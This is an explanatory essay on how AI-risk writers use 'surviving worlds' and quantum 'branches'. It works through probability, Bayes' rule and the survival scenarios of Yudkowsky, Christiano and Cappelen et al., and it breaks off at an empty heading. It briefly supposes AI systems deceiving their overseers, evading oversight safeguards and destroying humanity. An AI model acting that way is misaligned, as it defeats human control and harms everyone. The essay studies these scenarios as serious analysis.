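# Surviving worlds and Everett branches as a way of reasoning about AI risk

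## What people mean by surviving worlds and branches

Some writers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use "surviving worlds" to mean possible futures in which AI does not destroy humanity. Some of them also speak of "branches" in which humanity lives or dies, a term taken from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps dividing into separate histories. Both terms are common on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. They were spread mostly by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. Philosophers and physicists have developed careful accounts of possible worlds, of branches, and of what people may infer from the fact that they are alive. These accounts can help clarify what a statement about surviving worlds means, and whether it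 means anything more than an ordinary probability.

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. Near the end he complained that after more than twenty years he was still the one who had to write such a list, and added, "That's not what surviving worlds look like." Earlier that year he had written that the surviving worlds "look like people who lived inside their awful reality", not people who retreat into a hopeful assumption. In *What are the surviving worlds like?*, LessWrong user KvmanThinking (2025) asked about the variations of "the universal wave function" that still have something like human beings in them, and finished, "Conditional on our survival, how's life?" One commenter guessed that in those worlds a nuclear war or a biological weapon had set technology back, and that people had used the delay to come up with something better.

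David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, quotes Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, on how humanity's branches might divide. In Soares's illustration, humanity survives in 1% of branches, 1% end with an AI that makes paperclips, 1% with an AI that makes giant gold obelisks, and so on through the many pointless things an AI with the wrong goals might make.

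Soares is talking about physics, while Yudkowsky's two lines make sense without any knowledge of quantum mechanics. KvmanThinking's short post contains both ideas, starting with a wave function and ending with a conditional probability.

### Possible worlds and credence

Most people believe that history could have gone otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* notes that armies might have lost the battles they won, and that species that survived might have died off. Each of these alternatives, with every detail filled in, is a possible world, meaning one complete way things might be, for all someone knows. The actual world is also a possible world.

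Some philosophers think other possible worlds exist. In *Modal Realism*, David Lewis said that other worlds are literally things of the same sort as ours, and differ only in what goes on in them. People can use the notion without agreeing with Lewis. Someone who does not know what will happen can use possible worlds to list the possibilities and divide their confidence among them.

The entries in those books are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in claims, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A person's credences in all the worlds on the list add up to 1, and their credence in any claim is the sum of their credences in the worlds where that claim is true.

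Suppose someone divides the future into 100 possible worlds that they consider equally likely. They then mark each world by whether governments sign a strict AI treaty and whether humanity survives. The numbers here are invented.

| | Humanity survives | AI destroys humanity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict treaty | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No strict treaty | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

This person's credence that humanity survives is 30/100, or 0.3, and their credence that governments sign a treaty is 0.2. In this sense, a "surviving world" is any of the 30 worlds in the first column.

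The table also shows conditional probability, which is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. To find it, one keeps only the worlds in which the supposition holds and asks what share of those have the other feature:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If we suppose that humanity survives, only the first column remains, and the probability of a treaty is 12/30, or 0.4. If we suppose that there is a treaty, only the top row remains, and the probability of survival is 12/20, or 0.6. Both calculations start from the same 12 worlds but divide by different totals. People easily confuse the two, just as they confuse the chance that a sick person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is sick. If someone gives B zero credence, the formula divides by zero and has no answer.

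### Everett branches

A branch is a different kind of thing, and explaining it takes a little physics. Physicists describe one or more particles with a wave function, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each arrangement the particles could be in. A photon that meets a half-silvered mirror has one amplitude for passing through and another for bouncing off. Until something registers where it went, the photon behaves in some respects as if it had done both, which physicists call superposition. Yet a detector behind the mirror either clicks or stays silent. In the usual textbook account, the measurement "collapses" the wave function to a single outcome.

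In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed that collapse never happens. In his view, the wave function of the whole universe is real and always obeys the same equation. The standard illustration is Schrödinger's cat, which shares a sealed box with an unstable atom, a sensor and an explosive charge. If the equation holds for large things as well as small ones, the atom goes into a superposition of decayed and intact, the sensor into one of triggered and quiet, and the cat into one of dead and alive. Whoever opens the box then goes into a superposition of seeing a dead cat and seeing a live one. By then the two versions of events differ in the positions of so many particles that they have no effect on each other that anyone could detect. Physicists call this process decoherence. Each version contains a person who sees the cat either dead or alive, and each begins its own history.

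Those histories are Everett branches. Physicists often call them "worlds", which causes much of the confusion with possible worlds. Lev Vaidman's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002, revised June 2026) defines a world in this physical sense as the totality of large-scale objects, such as stars, cities, people and grains of sand, in a definite state. On his account, there is one universe, and it contains a great many such worlds. Each world has a single past and many futures, so one person today corresponds to many people in 2030, all of whom remember today.

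Contrary to common belief, human choices do not cause branching, which happens everywhere, in exploding stars as much as in laboratories. There is also no exact instant at which a branch divides, because "definite state" and "large-scale object" are approximate terms. For that reason, nobody can simply count branches like the 100 worlds in the table.

Physicists can give each branch a weight. This weight, which some writers call "measure" and Vaidman calls the "measure of existence", is the squared size of the branch's amplitude, and the weights of all branches add up to 1. If an experiment has two outcomes, A with amplitude 0.6 and B with amplitude 0.8, their weights are 0.36 and 0.64. If the experimenter runs it twice, the weights multiply along each path, giving 0.13 for A both times, 0.41 for B both times and a total of 0.46 for the two paths with one of each. Real experiments of this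 kind follow the weights, so over a thousand runs an experimenter would expect B about 640 times, rather than the 500 that someone counting kinds of outcome would expect.

Branch weight therefore plays the role of objective chance. Supporters of the interpretation disagree about why it should, given that every outcome happens in some branch. People also can't perceive the weight of their own branch. Vaidman writes that a person in a branch of tiny weight feels just as solid and sees just as bright a world as anyone else. When people speak carefully about "the share of branches in which humanity survives", they mean the total weight of those branches as a fraction of the weight of all the branches that descend from some starting point, usually the present.

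For practical purposes, people in one branch cannot affect other branches, so they can neither help nor consult their counterparts there. Vaidman describes a thought experiment in which a being with superhuman powers makes whole people interfere, as physicists do with photons, and so affects what happens in one branch by way of another, but nobody can do anything like this.

Physicists disagree about whether the other branches exist. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (July 2025) reports a survey that the journal *Nature* ran for the centenary of quantum mechanics. *Nature* wrote to more than 15,000 researchers, and over 1,100 people answered. The Copenhagen interpretation, which most textbooks teach, was the favourite of 36%. Another 17% chose views on which the wave function represents only what people know, and 15% chose many worlds.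 Only 24% thought their favoured interpretation was correct; the rest called it adequate, or useful in some circumstances. Experiments have not settled the matter because the interpretations broadly predict the same results.

Someone who rejects Everett's view can still use the table of 100 worlds, since it records only what a person believes. Everett's view may be true in some possible worlds and false in others, but whether it is true does not vary from branch to branch.

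### Where the idiom comes from

Yudkowsky has no doubt that the branches are real. In *Many Worlds, One Best Guess*, part of a series on quantum physics for a general audience, he argues that the quantum laws have passed every test so far, on steadily larger objects, and that the simplest assumption is that they hold at all sizes. Other versions of the Earth then follow from those laws without any extra assumption. He adds that a universe with single outcomes would need some faster-than-light influence to keep distant measurements correlated. He compares the probability that there is only one Earth with the probability that spinning black holes break a basic conservation law. He says he brings this up to explain "my habit of talking as if many-worlds is an obvious fact".

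Yudkowsky holds that such a belief need not change how a person lives, because "it all adds up to normality". According to LessWrong's *Egan's law*, the phrase, which is common on the forum, comes from the science-fiction writer Greg Egan's novel *Quarantine*. It means that a good explanation adds to what people understand without overturning what they already knew to be true. Apples kept falling after Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity. Likewise, if quantum mechanics is the right account of the world, it has always produced the ordinary world.

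In *Living in Many Worlds*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains what the slogan means in practice. People's choices influence only their own world's future, and the many-worlds interpretation leaves practical decisions largely unchanged. He advises readers to make the same decision, in almost all cases, whether they think of something as 90% probable or as happening in nine worlds out of ten. He recommends thinking in terms of worlds as an aid, because people handle bare probabilities badly. A reader who takes this advice will often switch between "probably" and "in most worlds" without thinking about physics.

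Many LessWrong writers also try to hold their beliefs as probabilities spread over rival hypotheses, so they naturally speak of "the worlds where alignment is easy" and "the worlds where alignment is hard". (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its makers intend.) Here, talking about worlds is a way to keep track of possibilities. The speaker does not know how hard the problem is and wants to think through each case separately.

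Some arguments in the same circle do concern physical branches. Matolcsi's post is about whether civilisations that survive could give an AI elsewhere a reason to spare the people in its power. In one version, humanity's successful branches compensate the AI on behalf of the branches that failed. That argument depends on how much weight the successful branches have, and Soares offered his percentages in reply to a proposal of this kind.

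### Observation selection effects

The remaining notion concerns evidence. In *My Secret Affinity for Many Worlds*, the science writer John Horgan looks back over his life and wonders how he has survived so long, when it seems likely that he would have died by now. Then he realizes that if he had died, he would not be there to wonder.

Invented figures make his remark exact. Suppose 100 people live dangerously when young, and 40 die of it while 60 reach old age and write their memoirs. A reader who learns about dangerous living only from the memoirs will see a survival rate of 100% instead of the true 60%, because the 40 who died wrote none. This happens even though every memoir is honest and accurate.

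This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain an observer. A statistician can correct for it in the memoirs by checking death records, but there are no such records for humanity as a whole, because nobody would be left to write them after an extinction. People who study the risk of human extinction therefore have to ask how strongly humanity's long survival suggests that the dangers were small, given that no one could have observed any other outcome.

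### Four things a speaker may be doing

With these notions it is possible to separate four uses of the talk, which the following sections take in turn.

A speaker may be describing what surviving worlds would be like. Yudkowsky was doing this when he said that surviving worlds do not leave the work to one person, and KvmanThinking was asking for the same sort of description. In the table, the first column gives this kind of information: 12 of the 30 surviving worlds, or 40%, have a treaty. We can't tell from that share whether survival is likely, because it would be the same if only 5 worlds in 100 survived and 2 of them had a treaty.

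The speaker may instead be stating a chance of survival, such as 30 worlds in 100 or 1% of branches. The kind of world matters here because the figure for worlds measures somebody's belief, while the figure for branches measures something physical. Soares holds that the two can differ, and that a person who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival need not think that humanity survives in 20% of branches.

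Other people treat humanity's survival so far as evidence and update their credences on it. For example, someone might argue that companies have released ever more capable AI systems for years and humanity is still alive, so the danger must be smaller than the pessimists feared. People who reason this way rule out the possible worlds in which the catastrophe has already happened, then see which hypotheses about the danger do best among the worlds that remain. Observation selection effects matter most for this use, because nobody could have observed that humanity had not survived.

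The last use is in making decisions. A person may act as if survival were given and plan only for the worlds in the first column. A researcher might reason that if AI advances very quickly, everyone dies whatever she does, so she may as well assume slow progress and choose her projects accordingly. She need not believe that progress will be slow, only that nothing she does could make a difference in the other worlds. Yudkowsky warned against this reasoning in the same 2022 post in which he described people living inside their awful reality.

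## What a claim about surviving worlds asserts

Yudkowsky's line about what surviving worlds look like comes from points 41 to 43, near the end of his 2022 list, where he describes several features he expects surviving worlds to have and says our world lacks them.

In point 41, Yudkowsky complains that he still had to write the list himself. He writes that he tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, and concludes that humanity has only one person who can do this. In point 42, he writes that surviving worlds had a written, public plan for survival decades before 2022, while every candidate plan in our world has gaping holes. Point 43 describes the wider culture of surviving worlds. Key people there look for the flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that job to critics. Half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment and made real progress.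 When someone warns of a danger that could kill everyone, experts answer with a plan for dealing with it or a reason why it won't happen.

The worlds in question are possible worlds, and Yudkowsky uses a description of some of them as evidence about which kind we live in. He doesn't set the reasoning out step by step, but it seems to need three premises:

1. If humanity is going to survive, it probably has a written, public plan by now.
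2. If AI is going to destroy humanity, such a plan is less likely to exist.
3. No such plan exists.

Survival is therefore less likely than it seemed before anyone looked for a plan. The same reasoning applies to the other features, such as "many people who can find the problems" or "talented physicists working on alignment."

Yudkowsky states premise 1 but mostly leaves the reader to supply premise 2, and the argument fails without it. For example, surviving worlds almost certainly have libraries, but doomed worlds do too, so we can't tell from the presence of libraries which kind of world we live in.

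### How much the absence of a plan proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose someone thinks survival and extinction equally likely before looking for a plan. They also think that 80% of surviving worlds have a plan, and that 30% of the worlds AI destroys have one. Spread over 1,000 possible worlds, these invented figures give:

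| | Plan | No plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| AI destroys humanity | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

The person looks and finds no plan, which leaves only the 450 worlds without one. Humanity survives in 100 of those, so the credence in survival falls from 50% to 22%:

P(survival given no plan) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.22

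The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Here it is 0.2/0.7, or 2/7, and multiplying the starting odds of survival by 2/7 gives the new odds.

Now suppose the same person thinks that only half of surviving worlds have a plan, and changes nothing else. The likelihood ratio becomes 5/7, and finding no plan lowers the probability of survival from 50% to about 42%. If 95% of surviving worlds have plans, the probability falls to 7%. If 30% do, the same share as in doomed worlds, it stays at 50%. The same observation can therefore lead to estimates from 7% to 50%, depending on what someone assumes about worlds that nobody has seen.

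The table also lets us check whether a reasoner is consistent. Finding a plan would have left 550 worlds, with survival in 400 of them, or 73%. A person with these credences therefore expected good news with probability 0.55 and bad news with probability 0.45, and the survival probabilities after each, weighted by those chances, average to the original 50%. To be consistent, anyone who treats the lack of a plan as a bad sign must also treat finding one as a good sign.

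The missing features Yudkowsky lists are probably not independent pieces of evidence. A civilisation that took the danger seriously would write a plan, train more people and draw physicists into the field, all for the same reason. If these three features were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 2/7, their absence would lower the probability of survival from 50% to about 2%. If they always came together, the lack of a plan would lower it to 22%, and the absence of the other two would not change it further.

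Some of the features are also too specific for their absence to mean much. Suppose half the string theorists move into alignment in 5% of surviving worlds and 1% of doomed ones. Seeing this would be strong evidence of survival, since it is five times as likely in a surviving world. Not seeing it would lower the probability of survival only from 50% to 49%, because most surviving worlds lack it too. The vivid details in point 43 help readers imagine a more serious civilisation, but they add little to the argument from absence.

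### Survivors with plans and planners who survive

"Surviving worlds have a plan" is a claim about P(plan given survival). A reader can easily misread it as "a world with a plan survives", which is a claim about P(survival given plan). In the table, the first is 80% (400/500) and the second is 73% (400/550), so confusing them makes little difference. They are close only because the person started out thinking that survival was as likely as extinction.

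A pessimist who starts with a 1% chance of survival gets a very different result from the same assumptions about plans. Of 1,000 worlds, humanity survives in 10, and 8 of those have a plan. AI destroys humanity in the other 990, and 297 of those also have a plan. So 80% of surviving worlds still have a plan, but humanity survives in only 8 of the 305 worlds with a plan, or under 3%.

After describing the worlds with plans, shared responsibility and an early start, Yudkowsky adds, "A lot of those better worlds will die anyways." He thinks the problem is so hard that people could do everything he asks for and still fail. So he expects plans to be common among surviving worlds without expecting most worlds with plans to survive. His remark also limits premise 2, because if many of the better worlds die, the share of doomed worlds with plans (30% in the table) should not be zero.

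The figures also do not show what a plan would accomplish. Plans might be common in surviving worlds only because sensible civilisations both write plans and avoid building dangerous machines. In that case, a careless civilisation that copied the survivors by writing a plan would be no safer.

### Where the likelihoods come from

Nobody has counted surviving worlds the way a doctor counts patients to find that 80% of those with some disease have a fever. The two plausible sources for the 80% figure for surviving worlds, or whatever figure Yudkowsky would use instead, are a theory of how plans prevent disaster and comparison with other dangerous technologies.

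Yudkowsky argues earlier in the list that people must align the first AI capable of killing everyone on the first try, because failure leaves nobody to try again. He thinks that with unlimited retries, humanity would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. Without retries, people have to work out most of the answer beforehand, and a world that hasn't done so can survive only by luck. If that is right, P(plan given survival) is high.

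In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He says that Yudkowsky often takes this to mean that nobody can learn anything from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejects. Researchers can study toy versions of the failures they fear, including an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its overseers. If they can learn this way, a civilisation might survive by improving its methods as it goes, without a complete plan decades ahead.

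The theory also has to include a view on how hard alignment is, and a simple model shows why this matters. Suppose alignment is either easy or hard. If it is easy, humanity survives with or without a plan. If it is hard, humanity survives half the time with a plan and never without one. Suppose also that one world in five has a plan in either case.

| | Half of worlds are easy | One world in 20 is easy |
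|---|---|---|
| Surviving worlds, out of 1,000 | 550 | 145 |
| Of these, worlds with a plan | 150 | 105 |
| P(plan given survival) | 27% | 72% |
| P(survival), before looking for a plan | 55% | 14.5% |
| P(survival given no plan) | 50% | 5% |

Plans are equally effective in both columns. Someone who thinks the problem may well be easy expects most surviving worlds to be lucky ones without a plan, and so learns little from not finding one. Not finding one is much more discouraging for someone who is almost sure the problem is hard, because they expect most survivors to have had a plan. The claim that surviving worlds have a plan therefore assumes that alignment is hard. Yudkowsky gives many arguments for this elsewhere in his list, but a reader who doubts them has no separate reason to accept his picture of the survivors.

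Christiano's disagreement is largely of this kind. His research focuses on cases where almost everything goes against humanity, but he thinks people "can get a lot of survival probability from easier worlds". He also thinks nobody knows yet how hard alignment is, because society has put very little effort into it.

The other source is experience with dangerous technologies. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, compares a possible ban on AI research with the international agreements against chemical weapons and the taboos against human cloning and eugenics. Not all of these cases support Yudkowsky's picture. Governments agreed to the main bans on chemical weapons after armies had used gas on a large scale. The taboo on human cloning came before anyone had cloned a person, but it needed no plan decades in advance.

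Yudkowsky could reply that gas attacks left survivors who could write treaties, and a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would not. The comparison also has a problem for both him and his critics, because humanity survived all of these dangers and at best they show how often survivors plan ahead. The calculation requires an estimate of how often doomed civilisations plan ahead too, and history has no examples of those. Smaller disasters, such as industrial accidents that people had foreseen, might serve as a rough substitute, but anyone using them would have to argue that civilisations fail in the same way as factories.

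### Other accounts of how humanity survives

Christiano denies premise 1. He does not think surviving worlds have a plan in the sense Yudkowsky wants, and he doubts that Yudkowsky has a clear picture of what successful plans look like in practice. He does agree that if the problem is severe and arrives quickly, humanity would be much better off with a clearer plan further in advance, even one it would have to adapt. These positions are consistent because having a plan may improve a world's chances even if most surviving worlds lack one, as in the left-hand column above.

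Cappelen and colleagues give a more systematic account of the alternatives. They begin with an argument that AI will destroy humanity, which has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each premise can fail in two ways. The result is four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
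- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI exists, and people reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues find difficulties with each route to survival. Recent progress, money and talent all count against a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but every country and company has a reason to cheat. Powerful AI systems may come into conflict with people over resources or attempts to control them. Oversight would have to be almost perfect for thousands of years, because even small risks add up over time. They also mention stranger possibilities, such as rescue by aliens, repeated good luck, or several hostile AI systems that restrain one another.

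"AI Survival Stories" estimates the chance of destruction by treating its four stories as layers of protection. It multiplies the probability that the first layer fails by the probability that each later layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. It does this for several imaginary people with different opinions. An "alignment fan", for example, gives technical plateau a 10% chance, cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 22%.

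The same figures imply a description of the surviving worlds. Dividing the chance that humanity survives by each route by the total chance of survival gives the last four columns here:

| Imaginary person | Humanity destroyed | Survivors: technical plateau | Survivors: cultural plateau | Survivors: alignment | Survivors: oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist (90% for each story) | 0.01% | 90% | 9% | 1% | under 1% |
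| Moderate optimist (50% for each) | 6% | 53% | 27% | 13% | 7% |
| Alignment fan | 22% | 13% | 23% | 46% | 18% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 48% | 10% | 55% | 26% | 10% |
| Pessimist (10% for each) | 66% | 29% | 26% | 24% | 21% |

Compared with Yudkowsky's surviving worlds, the pessimist's include a large group, the largest, in which nobody managed to build dangerous AI. Cappelen and colleagues say this required very little of us. Suppose an early plan exists in 80% of the worlds that survive through alignment or oversight, and in 30% of the other surviving worlds, the same share as in doomed worlds. The pessimist's P(plan given survival) is then about 0.52, which is close to the value that lowered survival to 42% in the earlier calculation, rather than the one that lowered it to 22%. Yudkowsky might object that a worldwide ban is itself a plan. If an early plan also exists in 80% of the worlds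 with a ban, the probability rises to about 0.65.

These shares depend partly on the order of the layers. A world with both a scientific barrier and a ban counts as a technical plateau because that layer comes first. The order affects what the typical surviving world looks like, but not the total chance of survival.

In Cappelen and colleagues' taxonomy, preventing an accident can leave humanity in more danger. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI that is about to destroy a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that people should let every accident happen, because accidents do harm and most would not lead to a ban. But if bans are an important route to survival, some surviving worlds look worse than ours for a while. One of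 KvmanThinking's commenters described similar worlds, where an earlier catastrophe set technology back.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the chance of destruction is significant, "for example at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of at most 80% must give extremely powerful AI at least a 20% chance of arriving. To keep the overall danger below 5%, alignment or oversight must then succeed more than 75% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are illustrations, and small changes to them have large effects. The pessimist's chance of destruction is more than 6,000 times the strong optimist's.

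Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, have put prices on a longer list of stories. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* asks what the reason will be if it does. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's.) Yudkowsky supplied most of the possible answers. In February 2026, when 593 people had traded, these were the answers priced above 2%:

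| Reason for the okay outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| Something simple works, such as training an AI on human data and rewarding kindness | 19% |
| Progress is slow and gradual enough for safe experiments to keep up | 18% |
| Something wonderful that no other answer describes | 16% |
| Ordinary alignment work proves easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 9% |
| AI systems successfully do the alignment research | 9% |
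| Humanity delays AI and makes a tremendous effort on alignment | 6% |
| A new kind of AI, much easier to align, overtakes deep learning | 6% |
| Early AI makes civilisation saner and better at coordinating | 5% |
| Worldwide agreement prevents powerful AI for long enough | 3% |

The traders gave a combined 9% to the two answers that most resemble the civilisation in point 43, the delay with a tremendous effort and the worldwide agreement. They gave 46%, about five times as much, to the three answers in which the problem turns out to be mild (simple training, gradual progress and easier alignment). A world could have a fine plan and still survive because the problem was easy, so the share of good outcomes that involve a plan may be higher than 9%.

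The prices deserve only modest trust. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, the answer that an AI nobody can align will happen to want a universe full of cheerful life stood at 3% when the market had 559 traders, 33% when it had 585, and 1.3% when it had 593. One trader remarked that the probabilities were very easy to move, and another said he bet mainly to bring ideas to the attention of influential people. Someone also complained that the dead cannot collect their winnings, but this hardly affects how the answers compare, since nearly all of them pay only if existing people are alive.

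"Okay" also means much more than survival in this market. An outcome qualifies only if it achieves at least 20% of the best future that AGI could have brought, and existing people do not die or suffer some other awful fate. Cappelen and colleagues count a world as surviving if humanity avoids extinction, near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful choice for a few thousand years, even if AI systems hold political power. Yudkowsky's standard in the 2022 list is lower than either, since he would call alignment solved if anyone at all were left alive. A future in which AI gives humanity one comfortable planet and keeps the galaxies would count as survival for Yudkowsky and perhaps for Cappelen and colleagues, but it would not count as okay in the market. People who give different shares of surviving worlds may therefore be using different definitions of survival.

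In a note to traders, Yudkowsky warns against drawing hope from the length of the list. People assign more probability to an outcome when somebody divides it into many separate stories and leaves the alternative whole. He writes that he can invent fifteen ways for things to go well, but good outcomes need not be any more likely as a result. The warning applies to the survival stories too. If the moderate optimist thinks of a fifth story and gives it the usual 50%, the estimated chance of destruction drops from 6% to 3%, although nobody has discovered anything. The opposite mistake is to make survival look hopeless by dividing it into a long series of steps that must all succeed.

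### Whether there really is no plan

People can check only premise 3 of the three by observation, and they still have to agree on what to look for. Christiano disputes the evidence in point 41. He regards Yudkowsky's list as mostly rhetoric or teaching, which other researchers had no particular reason to prioritize, and says more careful arguments about more important difficulties exist elsewhere. His example is an Alignment Research Center report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, which by his count describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, with about half of them overlapping. If he is right, our world has more people who can find the problems than Yudkowsky noticed. Yudkowsky allows that others might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up clearly, though he is not hopeful about this.

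They agree more about the plan. Christiano wrote in 2022 that no existing plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of revision, and that the general approach was to learn about the problem as it appeared.

Since then the leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, which they were still issuing and revising in 2025 and 2026. These typically say which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Premise 3 is probably still true on Yudkowsky's reading, because he wanted a plan for the survival of humanity that had existed for decades and could withstand criticism. On a looser reading it is no longer true, since the frameworks are written and public. Even if they counted, they would be weak evidence, because companies have commercial, legal and political reasons to publish them whether or not the safeguards will work. If such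 frameworks appear in 90% of surviving worlds and 80% of doomed ones, seeing them raises a 22% credence in survival to about 24%. Stronger evidence would be something that seldom happens in doomed worlds, such as a company following its framework when that meant giving up a profitable model to a competitor.

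## Is the share of surviving branches the probability of survival?

Suppose Ada and Ben each give humanity a 10% chance of surviving AI, and both accept the many-worlds interpretation. Ada is sure that the branches in which humanity survives have 10% of the total weight. Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy, in which case humanity survives in nearly every branch, and a 90% chance that it is so hard that humanity survives in almost none.

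Only Ada believes that humanity survives in a tenth of the branches. Ben is sure this is false. He expects the share to be close to one or close to zero, but he doesn't know which.

### How branch weights and credences combine

To turn beliefs about branches into a probability of survival, a person lists the hypotheses about how hard the problem is. They multiply their credence in each hypothesis by the branch weight of survival if it is true, then add the results:

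P(survival) = P(H1) × w1 + P(H2) × w2 + ...

P(H1) is the credence in the first hypothesis, and w1 is the total weight of the surviving branches if that hypothesis is true. The formula assumes that someone who knew the weight of the surviving branches, and had no other relevant information, should have a credence in survival equal to that weight. Lewis gave the name "Principal Principle" to the general rule that credence should match known objective chance.

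| Person | Hypothesis | Credence | Weight of surviving branches | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Survival is a matter of luck | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben | Alignment is easy | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.0999 |
| Ben | Alignment is very hard | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |

Ben's two products add up to just under 0.1, the same as Ada's total. A person's probability of survival is therefore a weighted average of the shares they think possible. It need not equal any of those shares, just as no family has 1.7 children even when that is the average.

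The true share is a definite number that nobody knows. *Everett Encyclopedia Chapter* describes Everett's theory as deterministic. The present state of the world and the laws of physics therefore fix the weight of the surviving branches. Ada and Ben disagree about what that weight is. People who reject many worlds can use the same formula with objective chance in place of branch weight.

Ada and Ben respond differently to new evidence. Suppose they hear of a distant planet whose inhabitants faced the same technical problem, with similar institutions and their own independent luck, and survived. Ada thinks the inhabitants were lucky and stays at 10%. Ben reasons that they would almost certainly have died if alignment were very hard, so it must be easy, and his probability that humanity survives rises to 99.8%. Ben also has more reason to fund research into how hard alignment is, since a conclusive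 answer would make him nearly certain whether humanity will survive.

### Facts that are the same in every branch

*Quantum immortality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts coin flips with a guess at the tenth digit of pi. The coins land differently in different branches, but the digit is the same in all of them, so someone who has already guessed is either right in every branch that follows or wrong in every one.

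Much of what people don't know about AI is like the digit. Whether a particular training method gives an AI the goals its makers intended may depend mainly on mathematics and computer science. Soares makes this point in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, using the example of a person who is 50/50 on survival because they can't tell whether the facts of computer science let civilisation "just bumble its way into AI alignment". That person's uncertainty doesn't imply that humanity survives in half the branches.

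Soares extends the point to society, where people don't know how easily argument would sway the public or how sensibly governments would respond if opinion shifted. He thinks facts like these have probably already determined the outcome, though nobody knows what it is. If so, humanity's situation is close to Ben's picture, and 10% is a poor guess at the share of surviving branches even if it is a good estimate of the probability of survival.

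Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, suspected that others in the discussion were confusing the ratio of surviving to doomed branches with people's uncertainty about that ratio. He noted that a person can express either as a probability about the future, but doubted that they imply the same behaviour.

### Could everyone die in every branch?

A LessWrong user asked what to read about the forum's habit of discussing "the worlds where" alignment is easy or hard, and users argued about the same distinction. Several answered that these are possible worlds, not Everett branches. One suggested imagining that an unknown computer program generated our world. Each program that could have done so counts as one world we might be in and has a probability.

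Another commenter wanted people to drop the habit. This critic thought it entirely possible, and was tempted to say probable, that AI research will kill everyone in every branch that descends from the present moment. A list of possible futures nearly always includes some in which humanity survives. Someone who calls those futures "branches" will easily assume that each one really happens somewhere, and therefore that humanity is bound to survive in some of them.

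One participant wrote that a 99% chance of annihilation guarantees survivors in 1% of worlds. The critic replied that this would follow only if all our uncertainty were about which branch we will end up in, but we are also uncertain about processes already under way that will end the same way in every branch. In the critic's view, humanity might die in all future branches, survive in all of them, or survive in only some.

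The critic's main example was a computer that takes ten minutes to do a calculation whose correct answer is 63. The universe branches constantly during those ten minutes, yet the computer reliably gives 63. If the programmer has made a mistake and the computer gives 62, it gives 62 in practically every branch, because the error was there from the start. Computers would be useless if differences between branches often changed their results, because nobody can choose which branch they end up in. Like the wrong answer, humanity's fate might already be fixed but not yet known.

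An opponent with more training in physics objected to the word "every". Suppose a cosmic ray flips one of the computer's registers with probability 10^-12, the calculation fails only if 20 registers go wrong, and error correction means it takes ten physical flips to spoil one register. The calculation fails with probability 10^-2400. All the world's computers, at about 10^22 operations a second, would produce such a failure once in roughly 10^2370 years, but branches in which it happens still exist. The opponent added that engineers design computers to be predictable, whereas the Earth is full of chaotic processes that magnify small disturbances. Somebody might solve alignment at the last minute, governments might reach an agreement, or some disaster might stop civilisation before it builds the dangerous machine. Humanity would die in every branch only if no such event saved it in any of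 them.

The opponent is right about the literal claim, and the critic later conceded that it was a poor example. But a branch of weight 10^-2400 is no reason for hope. The critic pointed out that the two of them were far more likely to have misunderstood quantum physics. The critic put humanity's chance of survival at 1% or more because people are bad at predicting anything so complicated, and that reason for hope doesn't depend on the universe branching.

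By the end they agreed about most of this. The opponent accepted that people should not confuse possible worlds with Everett branches, and thought that uncertainty about our models is much larger than quantum uncertainty for the outcome of AI. The opponent still held that some surviving branches almost certainly exist, but did not claim that they account for most of humanity's chance of survival.

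### Some branches, most branches and a likely outcome

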